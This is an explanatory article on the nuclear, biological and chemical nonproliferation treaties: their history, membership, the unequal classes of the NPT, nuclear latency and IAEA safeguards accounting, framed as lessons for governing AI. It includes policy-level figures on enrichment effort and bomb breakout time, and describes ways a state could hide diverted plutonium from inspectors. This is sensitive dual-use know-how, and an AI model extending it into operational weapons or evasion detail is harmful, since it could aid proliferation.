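# Nonproliferation regimes for dual-use technologies: who may possess them, the duty to disarm, the states outside, and lessons for AI

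## Dual-use technologies and the treaties that govern them

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A nonproliferation regime is the set of treaties, inspectorates and export rules that states use to try to stop the dangerous use of such a technology from spreading while its peaceful use continues. The regimes for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons each have one main treaty: the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Governments wrote all three for sciences and industries they did not want to give up. Many governments are in a similar position with artificial intelligence, so *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) looks for lessons for AI in these agreements, the US-Russian arms treaties and a group of exporting states.

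### Enrichment, reprocessing and the hard step

The gas centrifuge is the standard example of dual use. Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights), uranium-235 and the slightly heavier uranium-238. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, and it makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and a bomb typically takes about 90%. Raising that share is called enrichment.

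In a centrifuge plant, operators turn uranium into a gas and feed it into tall, thin rotors that spin at very high speed. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. A pipe carries this richer gas to the next centrifuge, and the step repeats through a cascade of hundreds or thousands of machines. The same machines can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. To make bomb material, operators can rearrange the pipes or feed the product back in at the start.

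Enriching reactor fuel to weapons grade takes less work than the percentages suggest. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. In 4% fuel there are 24, and at 20% there are four, so a plant that makes fuel has already removed most of the uranium-238. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in units of separative work. Reaching 4% takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, and reaching 20% takes about nine tenths. A country with an entirely legal fuel industry can therefore be quite close to a bomb.

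The other route uses plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A large power reactor makes roughly 200 kg of it a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, treats about 8 kg as enough that it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. But the plutonium is inside spent fuel that is radioactive enough to kill anyone who handles it unshielded. In reprocessing, workers shielded by thick walls use remote equipment to chop up the fuel, dissolve it in acid and chemically separate the plutonium. It can then go into fresh reactor fuel or a weapon.

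The hard step in making a nuclear bomb is getting fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. More than 80% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced this material. About 4% went on the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the weapons. The designers thought the uranium bomb so simple that they did not test it before the United States dropped it on Hiroshima, though they did test the plutonium bomb, which is harder to design. Design knowledge leaks and nobody can take it back, but an enrichment plant is a large industrial site that inspectors can visit and whose special parts exporters can refuse to sell. Diplomats therefore built the nuclear regime around controlling fissile material. Its two main tools are safeguards, meaning the IAEA's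 accounting, surveillance and inspection of nuclear material, and supplier groups, in which exporting states agree which goods need a licence.

Chemistry and biology have no bottleneck of that kind. Thiodiglycol, a solvent used in inks and dyes, can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs for states that have not joined, describes biological weapons as relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal compared with the other kinds. So the drafters of the BWC based its limits on purpose. A party may keep dangerous microbes, but only in types and quantities that a peaceful or protective purpose can justify. It may hold a few vials of anthrax for vaccine research, for example, but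 would find it very hard to justify a tonne.

### How the treaties came about

In March 1946 the US government published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the first plan for controlling a dual-use technology and a more radical one than any that followed. It was named after the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public official David Lilienthal, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer contributed much of the thinking. The report argued that inspection alone would fail. If nations ran their own enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, inspectors would always have to guess at their intentions, because legal and illegal work would look alike for most of the process. The report proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, and leave only the harmless work to nations. Detection would then be much easier, because any enrichment plant run by a nation would itself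 be a violation.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. The Baruch Plan added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing weapons to come before controls. It also refused to give up the veto. The plan won a vote in the UN's atomic energy commission that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but then failed in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952.

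By then it was no longer realistic to keep the technology out of national hands. In his December 1953 speech to the UN, known as Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower proposed nearly the opposite, that countries get help with civilian nuclear energy, supervised by a new international agency. The IAEA was established in 1957, and Wasil and colleagues describe its mandate as both promoting peaceful nuclear energy and limiting military use. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had warned against this arrangement, in which nations own the dangerous plants and inspectors monitor them. But it was the one governments would accept, and the nuclear regime still works that way.

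After France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, the two superpowers came to see a common interest in limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Its text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, separates the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 from all the rest, who promise never to acquire one. In return, the rest keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties undertake to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. Article V also promises the non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers of the time hoped to use for digging canals and harbours, at a price that excludes the cost of research, though little came of this in practice. Because such explosives could also be used as weapons, the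 treaty forbids those states to have any nuclear explosive device, whatever they call it.

The law on chemical and biological weapons is older, dating to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* notes that the protocol still forms part of the wider regime. It prohibits the use of these weapons but left states free to make and store them, and many joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind. Negotiators later split the two subjects because a biological ban looked easier to reach, and the United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969. The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, as the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The chemical treaty took far longer. Twelve years of talks ended in September 1992, and the CWC opened for signature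 in Paris in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997 with 87 parties. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which its founders modelled on the IAEA, began work the same day.

### The three treaties side by side

| | NPT | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened; in force | 1968; 1970 | 1972; 1975 | 1993; 1997 |
| What it bans | Non-nuclear-weapon states may not acquire nuclear explosives; nuclear-weapon states may not transfer them or help others to get them | Developing, making, storing, acquiring or transferring germs and toxins without a peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them | Developing, making, storing, acquiring, transferring or using chemical weapons |
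| Whom it binds | Two classes of party, with different duties | All parties alike | All parties alike |
| Who inspects | IAEA | Nobody; parties exchange annual reports | OPCW |
| Who decides on a breach | The IAEA's Board of Governors for safeguards, then the UN Security Council | The Security Council, if a party complains to it | The OPCW's member states; grave cases go on to the UN |
| Parties, latest count | 191, with North Korea | 189 | 193 |
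| Signed but not party | None | Egypt, Haiti, Somalia, Syria | Israel |
| Neither signed nor joined | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan | Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea, Israel | Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan |

Sources differ on two of the totals. For the NPT, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* gives 191 states, while the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* gives 190, or 191 with North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The parties have never settled whether that withdrawal took effect. For the BWC, SIPRI gives 190 and UNODA 189. The lower figure is probably right, because CBW Events (2025), which follows the treaty's meetings in Geneva, recorded Comoros and Kiribati as the 188th and 189th parties when they joined in 2025, with eight states outside the treaty.

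None of the three treaties has its own court to rule on breaches. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of 35 states, can report a country to the Security Council but cannot impose sanctions itself. A United Nations background document (2025) explains that parties to the BWC can consult one another about a problem or ask the Security Council to investigate an alleged breach. The CWC gives its members somewhat more power. Under Article XII, they can restrict an offender's rights and must bring particularly grave cases to the UN, as India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention explains in *Information About the Convention*. They took away Syria's vote in 2021 and gave it back in July 2026, as Euronews reported in *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). But serious cases under any of the treaties tend to end up at the Security Council, where permanent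 members still have the veto that Baruch argued against unsuccessfully in 1946. Those five members are also the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

### Signing, ratifying, acceding, withdrawing

A government that signs one of these treaties expresses its intention to join, but the state becomes a party, bound by the treaty's terms, only when it ratifies. Until then, under the general law of treaties, it has only the much weaker duty to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. To ratify, the state completes its own constitutional procedure, often a vote in parliament, and then gives a formal document to a depositary, the government or official that keeps the treaty's records. This can take years. Australia signed the NPT in February 1970 and ratified it in January 1973, according to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* entry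 in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

States that missed the signature period can join a treaty in a single step by acceding, as Albania did with the NPT in 1990 and Algeria in 1995. A newly independent country may instead succeed to a treaty that already applied to its territory under a former ruler. A state's duties are the same however it joins. Cost is unlikely to be keeping the last few states out of the BWC, since UNODA estimates the contribution at $64 for Chad and $11,922 for Israel.

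"Party" and "non-party" are therefore safer terms than "signatory" and "non-signatory" for describing whether a state is bound by a treaty. Albania never signed the NPT but is fully bound by it. Israel signed the CWC in 1993 but is not bound by it because it has not ratified it. The OPCW (2025) lists Israel as the only state in this position, and notes that it sent six observers to an annual conference of the organisation, where Israel's ambassador also gave a statement. A country's status under one treaty is also a poor guide to its status under others. Egypt is a party to the NPT, has signed but not ratified the BWC, and has neither signed nor ratified the CWC.

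Parties can also leave. Article X of the NPT allows a state to withdraw if the state itself decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all other parties and to the Security Council, and must say what the events are. The CWC's clause, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XVI Duration and Withdrawal*, uses nearly the same words, also leaves the decision to the withdrawing state, and requires 90 days' notice.

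Iran has come close to using the NPT's withdrawal clause. In September, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reported that Iranian lawmakers were pushing to speed up a withdrawal bill. On 23 November, a senior deputy said that several drafts were ready and awaited a decision from the country's leadership (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026). The three months start only when Iran gives notice of withdrawal, which a draft bill does not do.

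### Nonproliferation, disarmament and arms control

People often use "nonproliferation," "disarmament" and "arms control" interchangeably. Nonproliferation means stopping the spread of a weapon to those who do not have it. Disarmament means giving up existing weapons. Arms control sets limits among possessors who intend to keep their weapons. New START, the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026. It did not bind any other country, so new countries could still have acquired nuclear weapons while it was in force.

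The BWC and the CWC combine nonproliferation with disarmament by banning the weapons for every party. Under the CWC, the United States and Russia each had to destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. Obligations under the NPT differ between parties. For most of them, the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons took effect on the day they joined, while the five nuclear-weapon states must negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline for finishing.

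## How a treaty decides who may possess a weapon and who may not

Article IX(3) of the NPT, in UNODA's copy of the text, classes a state as a nuclear-weapon state if it had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The article does not name the five countries that qualify, and a state's conduct, alliances and security needs do not affect its class. China first tested a device a little over two years before the cut-off. India first tested one in May 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to give up its bombs.

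Because the definition refers to a past event, nothing a state does later can change its class. If Britain dismantled its last warhead, it would still be a nuclear-weapon state, and the treaty would not stop it from building another. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia alone took over its status. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had thousands of Soviet warheads on their territory, but they joined as non-nuclear-weapon states and sent the warheads to Russia. South Africa secretly built six bombs, took them apart and joined in 1991, also as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

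### What each class must do

| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| I | May not transfer nuclear explosives, or control over them, to anyone; may not help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them | No duty |
| II | No duty | May not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear explosives, or seek or receive help in making them |
| III(1) | No duty | Must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities |
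| III(2) | May supply nuclear material and special equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards | The same |
| IV | Right to peaceful nuclear energy | The same, "in conformity with Articles I and II" |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on disarmament | The same |

In a declassified explanation of the draft treaty, published by the National Security Archive, American officials described Articles I and II as the core of the treaty and Article II as the counterpart of Article I. The two articles do not match exactly. A nuclear-weapon state may not give a bomb to anyone, even another nuclear-weapon state, but the ban on helping with manufacture covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states. American help with British warheads is therefore lawful. No article expressly forbids one non-nuclear-weapon state from helping another build a bomb, although the export rule in Article III(2)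 would cover much of that help.

The parties could change the classes by moving the date, but Article VIII makes this close to impossible. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, which is 96 if there are 191. That majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal is circulated. Energy News Africa's *IAEA Elects New Members To Its Governing Board* (2025) lists the 2025–2026 Board, on which India and Pakistan were the only members outside the NPT. Any of the other 33 members, including China, Jordan and Togo, could have blocked India's admission as a nuclear-weapon state. The same states must then ratify the amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. The parties have never amended the treaty, and they made it permanent in 1995 through a separate procedure that left the classes unchanged.

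### How close to a bomb a state may lawfully go

Suppose a non-nuclear-weapon state with one large power reactor decides to make its own fuel. It may mine uranium, build centrifuges and enrich the uranium, provided it declares the material and lets the IAEA inspect it. The treaty sets no limit on the level of enrichment. Even enrichment to 90% is lawful for a peaceful use, and some research reactors run on such fuel.

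A year's fuel for the reactor takes roughly 130,000 units of separative work. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb, and producing that much at weapons grade from natural uranium takes about 6,000 units. The fuel plant could therefore enrich enough uranium for about twenty bombs a year. If the operators start from reactor fuel, two thirds of the work is already done, and the plant can do the remaining 2,000 units for one bomb in under a week, not counting the time to rearrange the pipes. Building the plant and running it for fuel does not breach the treaty, but using it to make a bomb would.

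A non-nuclear-weapon state may also separate and store plutonium. At the end of 2023 Japan owned more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it in Britain and France. The eight or nine tonnes in Japan would be enough for about a thousand bombs at 8 kg each. Japan has declared this material to the IAEA and is not breaking any rules.

The dispute is over the next stage, turning fissile material into a weapon. Article II forbids a non-nuclear-weapon state to "manufacture" a bomb, but the negotiators did not define the word. In *Cablegram from Bailey to Department of External Affairs*, an Australian diplomatic message, Bailey pointed out that the treaty deals only with what it prohibits. How broadly one reads "manufacture" therefore determines how much research and development the treaty rules out, and a nuclear-weapon state could lawfully help with any activity short of manufacture.

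In 1968, William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told the Senate what he thought would count as manufacturing a nuclear weapon. Building a prototype bomb would count, and so would making parts that have no use except in a bomb. Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme would not, as long as it was under safeguards. Cases in between would depend on purpose, and facts showing that the state was seeking a bomb would tend to show a breach. An appendix to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2009) includes his remarks at length.

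Purpose is hard to prove, though, because engineers use precisely timed explosives and computer models of shock waves for many things besides bombs. *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, a law article on the phrase "peaceful purposes" in Article IV, notes that little guidance exists on what the phrase covers. American officials have instead listed warning signs, such as unmarked nuclear facilities.

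Some governments wanted to give suspected states the benefit of the doubt. In May 1968 the Dutch delegate at the UN, Henri Eschauzier, called for a "clear presumption" that nuclear assistance would not go into weapons. The course slides Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) quote the speech and summarize the common view as three conditions: the activity is non-explosive and declared peaceful, it has a conceivable civilian application, and it is open to international inspection. An enrichment plant meets all three. Sweden's negotiator, Alva Myrdal, had wanted to stop states earlier on the path to a weapon. In 1966 she compared that path to a ladder with many rungs, with a ban on manufacture near the top.

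Whether to read the right to peaceful use generously or strictly depends partly on what one thinks the treaty is for. An earlier lecture from the same course, Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), frames this as a choice between two fears, the spread of the bomb and a superpower arms race. If the main fear was the spread of weapons, a strict reading makes sense. But if the treaty was mainly a bargain to end the arms race, sharing the technology freely was part of what the nuclear-weapon states owed in return.

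A state can therefore stop just short of a bomb without breaking the treaty, a position that specialists call nuclear latency. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) include warnings from American officials that countries could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", then withdraw from the treaty and quickly get weapons. Latency may give a government some of a bomb's deterrent value, but its neighbours have to guess what it intends. In June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Enrichment to that level did not in itself breach the NPT, although the IAEA's Board found that month that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to account for other material and activities.

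### One rule for every state

The CWC, the BWC and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017, forbid every member to possess the weapons they cover. A state that has such weapons can join, but it must then destroy them. The prohibition treaty also forbids its members to let another country station nuclear weapons on their territory. The NPT does not expressly mention such stationing.

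Applying the same rule to every member does not by itself attract or repel states. The CWC does this and the NPT does not, yet they have almost the same number of parties. The CWC and the nuclear prohibition treaty both ban a weapon for all members, but they differ in what the possessors were ready to give up. By the time the CWC opened for signature, Washington and Moscow had already agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. No nuclear-armed state has joined the prohibition treaty. A universal ban on a weapon that its owners still want will mostly bind states that already did without it.

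The NPT's unequal rule did bring nuclear-armed states into the treaty, though France and China didn't join until 1992. But it makes joining harder for states that got the bomb too late to qualify as permitted possessors. India, Israel and Pakistan would have to disarm to join, while five other possessors need not. The damage to the treaty's legitimacy is harder to measure, but it was there from the beginning. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in June 1968, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia opposed it, and the IAEA's record of the vote lists 21 abstentions, including Argentina, Brazil, France and India. Under a universal ban, by contrast, a member that accuses another state of having the weapon has at least promised not to have it itself.

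### Seats and votes

States also have unequal standing in the bodies that judge compliance. Under the Statute of the IAEA, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. The Statute divides the world into eight areas, and the Board also designates the most advanced member from each area that has none of the ten. Wasil and colleagues count 13 seats guaranteed this way. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 members for two years, and 20 of them may not run for the same kind of seat immediately afterwards. Most Board decisions need a simple majority, and no member has a veto.

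The IAEA Statute assigns designated seats on the Board of Governors according to nuclear technology rather than nuclear weapons, so Canada, Japan and India all had them on the first Board in 1957. India still sits on the Board and can vote on whether NPT parties have kept their safeguards agreements, although it has never accepted the treaty's duties.

Governments have argued for seventy years about who gets seats on the IAEA's Board. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the argument through the agency's archives. At the 1956 drafting talks, India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. In a later review, the United States acknowledged that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members". Pakistan proposed that only the nuclear-weapon states should have permanent seats, but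 found little support. Since 2015, Iran has complained that a "quasi-permanent membership" keeps most countries subordinate to a body they can never join.

In 1999 the IAEA's General Conference approved expanding the Board to 43 seats, 18 designated and 25 elected, but the change is still not in force. Two thirds of the members must accept it, and as new members joined, the number needed rose from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025. Only 68 had accepted by then. The Board and the Conference must also each approve, by 90% of those voting, a list that assigns every member to an area. The list would have to include Israel, which Arab states have refused to accept in the Middle East and South Asia area. According to Mayhew, 12 members still belong to no area and so cannot stand for election.

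Chemical weapons inspectors answer to the OPCW's Executive Council, on which no state has a permanent seat. Under Article VIII of the CWC, the parties elect all 41 members for two-year terms. As a rule, 16 seats go to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions, but regional groups choose whom to put forward and may weigh other factors too. Decisions of substance need two thirds of the whole council, or 28 votes, so any 14 members can block one.

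Because of this difference, Russia has lost its seat at the OPCW but kept its seat at the IAEA. It lost the OPCW seat for the first time in November 2023, when most states voted for Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine, according to the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected*. On 24 November 2026 it failed to win a seat for the fourth year running, getting 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia, according to Ukrainian National News (2026). The Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) reported that Russia's envoy complained that countries with common military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the seats, enough to block decisions if they voted together. At the IAEA, Russia's seat does not depend on a vote of all the members. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026) called it "unacceptable" that Russia, as a designated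 member, was still violating another member state's sovereignty, but acknowledged that the Board's decision followed the Statute.

At the Security Council, the inequality is much greater, because a permanent member can use its veto to protect itself or a friend. The Council's founders gave the veto to the main victors of the Second World War in 1945, before the NPT existed and regardless of who had tested a bomb. Taiwan's government still held China's seat when the NPT opened for signature. The permanent members have matched the treaty's nuclear-weapon states only since 1971, when Beijing took over that seat.

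### Nuclear sharing and security assurances

Some non-nuclear-weapon states rely on another country's nuclear weapons for protection. By outside estimates, the United States keeps about a hundred nuclear bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, and some allied air crews train to drop them. During the NPT talks, the United States considered going further and creating a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with mixed crews. The Soviet Union objected, chiefly because West Germans would have had some control over the weapons. Shaker (2016), a history of the negotiations, describes the resulting compromise, which depended on what counts as a transfer of weapons.

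Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons or of control over them. The United States argues that the bombs it keeps in allied countries are not transferred, because they stay in American custody in peacetime. It would release them to allied aircraft only after a decision to go to war, and it told its allies that the treaty would then no longer apply. Critics reply that Article II, which bars non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving nuclear weapons, has no exception for war, and that an air force that trains for years to use a weapon is preparing to receive it. Russia long made the same objection, but it has since placed nuclear weapons in Belarus, also a non-nuclear-weapon state, and defends this on the same ground, that it keeps control.

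Countries without such an ally have asked for promises instead. A negative security assurance is a promise not to use nuclear weapons against a state, and a positive one is a promise to help it if somebody else does. The NPT contains neither. In June 1968 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union promised to seek immediate action in the Security Council if a non-nuclear-weapon party faced nuclear attack, but an attacker with a veto could stop the Council from acting. All five nuclear-weapon states gave negative assurances in 1995, and all but China attached conditions. These are declarations of policy, which a later government can change. Legally binding versions exist mainly in regional agreements, such as the one for Latin America, whose protocol all five have ratified.

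Ukraine's experience made such promises less credible. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders when it gave up its Soviet warheads in 1994, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Security assurances came up again at the 2026 NPT review conference, the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years?* (2026) cites independent observers who accused the five nuclear-weapon states of jointly intimidating other delegations to block concrete measures, including assurances that those delegations' countries would not face nuclear attack or threats.

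### Is the treaty discriminatory?

India has objected most persistently to the treaty's unequal treatment of states. During the negotiations its delegate, V. C. Trivedi, said that inspecting only peaceful reactors was like locking up law-abiding citizens while lawbreakers walked the streets. After India's tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". France made a similar complaint in the 1960s, though it already had the bomb and stood to gain from the treaty. President de Gaulle objected that such a treaty would bring no disarmament, only "a strengthening of the monopolies of the great powers" (quoted in Dombey, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*).

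Academic critics have challenged the reasons given for dividing states into two classes. In a 1999 article on nuclear weapons in the Western imagination, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson examined the usual arguments for keeping the bomb from poorer countries, which are that they cannot afford it, that deterrence between them would be unstable, and that their governments lack the technical skill or political restraint to keep it safe. Gusterson replied that the United States had spent heavily on weapons despite poverty at home and had its own history of accidents and close calls. If such problems disqualify a country, they disqualify some of the five as well. The date in Article IX(3) is open to the same objection, because it selects the states that built weapons early, regardless of how carefully they handle them.

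Defenders mostly concede that the rule is unequal but argue that no equal rule was available. According to VCDNP's *The Evolution of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime, 1945-1970* (2020), many informed observers in the mid-1960s assumed that the number of nuclear-armed states would rise as design information and uranium became easier to get. Giving every state the right to the bomb would have sped up that spread. The Baruch Plan, an attempt to ban the bomb for everyone, had already failed, and neither superpower was about to disarm. The remaining option was to freeze the number of nuclear-armed states, which left the existing ones with their weapons.

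They also argue that the freeze serves the states it binds. For most countries, the most likely nuclear threat would come from a neighbour. A country that gives up the bomb gets the same promise from its neighbours, and inspectors check that they keep it. Argentina without a bomb is safer if Brazil has none either, regardless of what the United States keeps. Joseph Nye, an American political scientist who had worked on nonproliferation in the Carter administration, argued in 1985 that states could reasonably accept such an inequality if the alternative was more dangerous for everyone, but only if the possessors worked to reduce the risks their weapons imposed on others.

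The claim that no better bargain was available is the weaker half of this defence. In 1965 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. India and Sweden wanted the treaty to require the possessors to stop testing and stop making fissile material. The two classes would have remained, but both would have had specific obligations. The superpowers refused, and nobody can know whether they would have agreed if more countries had held out. The argument about neighbours is stronger, because it holds even if the possessors never disarm. It helps a country like India less, because the treaty allowed its neighbour China to keep nuclear weapons.

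## How nuclear inspectors check that material has not been diverted

A non-nuclear-weapon state meets its duty under Article III of the NPT by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all the state's peaceful nuclear material and usually follows a model text from the early 1970s. Inspectors can mostly avoid the dispute over what counts as "manufacture" of a bomb, because their job is to find out where the material is. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines diversion as removing material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown", so if plutonium is missing, inspectors do not have to show what the state wanted it for.

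### Accounts, inspections and a yearly conclusion

A state first tells the IAEA what nuclear plants it has or plans to build, how each is laid out and how material moves through it. Each plant has one or more material balance areas, zones where staff can measure all nuclear material that enters or leaves, and the operator keeps a ledger for each zone. The ledger must record deliveries, shipments and changes inside the plant. For example, a reactor uses up uranium-235 and produces plutonium, so its operator calculates both amounts. Staff take stock of all the nuclear material on hand, usually about once a year.

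The operator reports to a national authority, which passes the accounts to the IAEA. In Japan, 2,177 holders of controlled material filed 4,958 accounting reports in 2025, and the national authority spent 144 person-days on its own inspections (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2026). Uranium ore is outside this system, and the full procedures begin once the uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

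IAEA inspectors then check the accounts against the material. They compare the ledgers with the state's reports, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and measure the gamma rays and neutrons from the uranium or plutonium inside. They also send small samples to a laboratory. Before leaving, they may seal containers and set up cameras so they do not have to remeasure everything on the next visit. During 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, checked more than 24,000 seals and kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

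Inspectors need all these methods because a state could cheat in several ways. It could falsify records, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors have gone. Comparing the shipper's records with the receiver's can expose a false entry, and measuring radiation can expose a dummy. Inspectors can detect borrowing by visiting both plants on the same day or by checking the seals and cameras for signs that material was moved.

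After inspecting a state, the IAEA sends it the results. Once a year, the IAEA also draws a conclusion about each state from all the information available to the agency, and reports these conclusions to its Board of Governors.

### How much material, and how soon

No inspectorate could detect the loss of every gram, so the IAEA sets a threshold called the significant quantity. Its glossary defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. Inspectors aim to detect the sudden removal of that amount within a period called the timeliness goal, which depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

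| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
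| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, practised with substitute materials and finished the rest of the bomb. The IAEA may accept longer detection times in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

### Checking a sample

A store might hold 400 sealed containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A thief who emptied whole containers would have to empty four to get a significant quantity, which is 8 kg. Inspectors can open and measure a random sample, and they need to know how large it should be.

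Let N be the number of containers, n the number checked and d the number that make up the goal quantity. Any one empty container escapes the check with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all d of them escape is then about (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectors will accept a chance β of missing the theft, they set the two equal and solve for n:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1. Its fourth root is 0.562, so the inspectors must check 43.8% of the containers, or about 175. For a 50% chance, they need to check only about 64. Larger containers would require more checks. If each held 8 kg, the thief would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 360 of the 400 to have a 90% chance of finding it.

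The thief could also take a little from many containers. If the thief removes half the plutonium from eight of them, inspectors need to sample only about 100, but they need an instrument that can tell a half-full container from a full one. Removing 20 g from all 400 also yields 8 kg. Inspectors would then need to sample only three containers, but they would have to measure each to better than 1%, which usually takes laboratory analysis. They therefore check many items quickly and a few very precisely.

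### Why large plutonium plants are hard to inspect

Counting containers does not work in a reprocessing plant, where plutonium flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid. There inspectors depend on a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and ends with 508 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. The difference may be due to theft, plutonium stuck in the pipes or measurement error. It is rarely exactly zero in a plant that handles liquids or powders, so inspectors compare it with the error they expect. The IAEA's glossary gives the expected uncertainty as 0.2% for enrichment plants, 0.5% for factories that make plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. These values date from the 1970s, but the IAEA still considers them achievable in normal operation.

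Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. At a plant that size, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors set an alarm so that measurement error alone would trigger it one year in twenty, it would go off when about 130 kg appeared to be missing. Stealing 8 kg during the year would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. A thief would have to take roughly 260 kg before inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing from the yearly balance.

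In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005), a physicist at an American environmental group, reached a similar result from the differences found at reprocessing plants, which he put at 0.5 to 1% of the material processed. He concluded that a state could divert a significant quantity undetected in about a month from a large plant, or in about a year from a pilot plant a tenth of the size.

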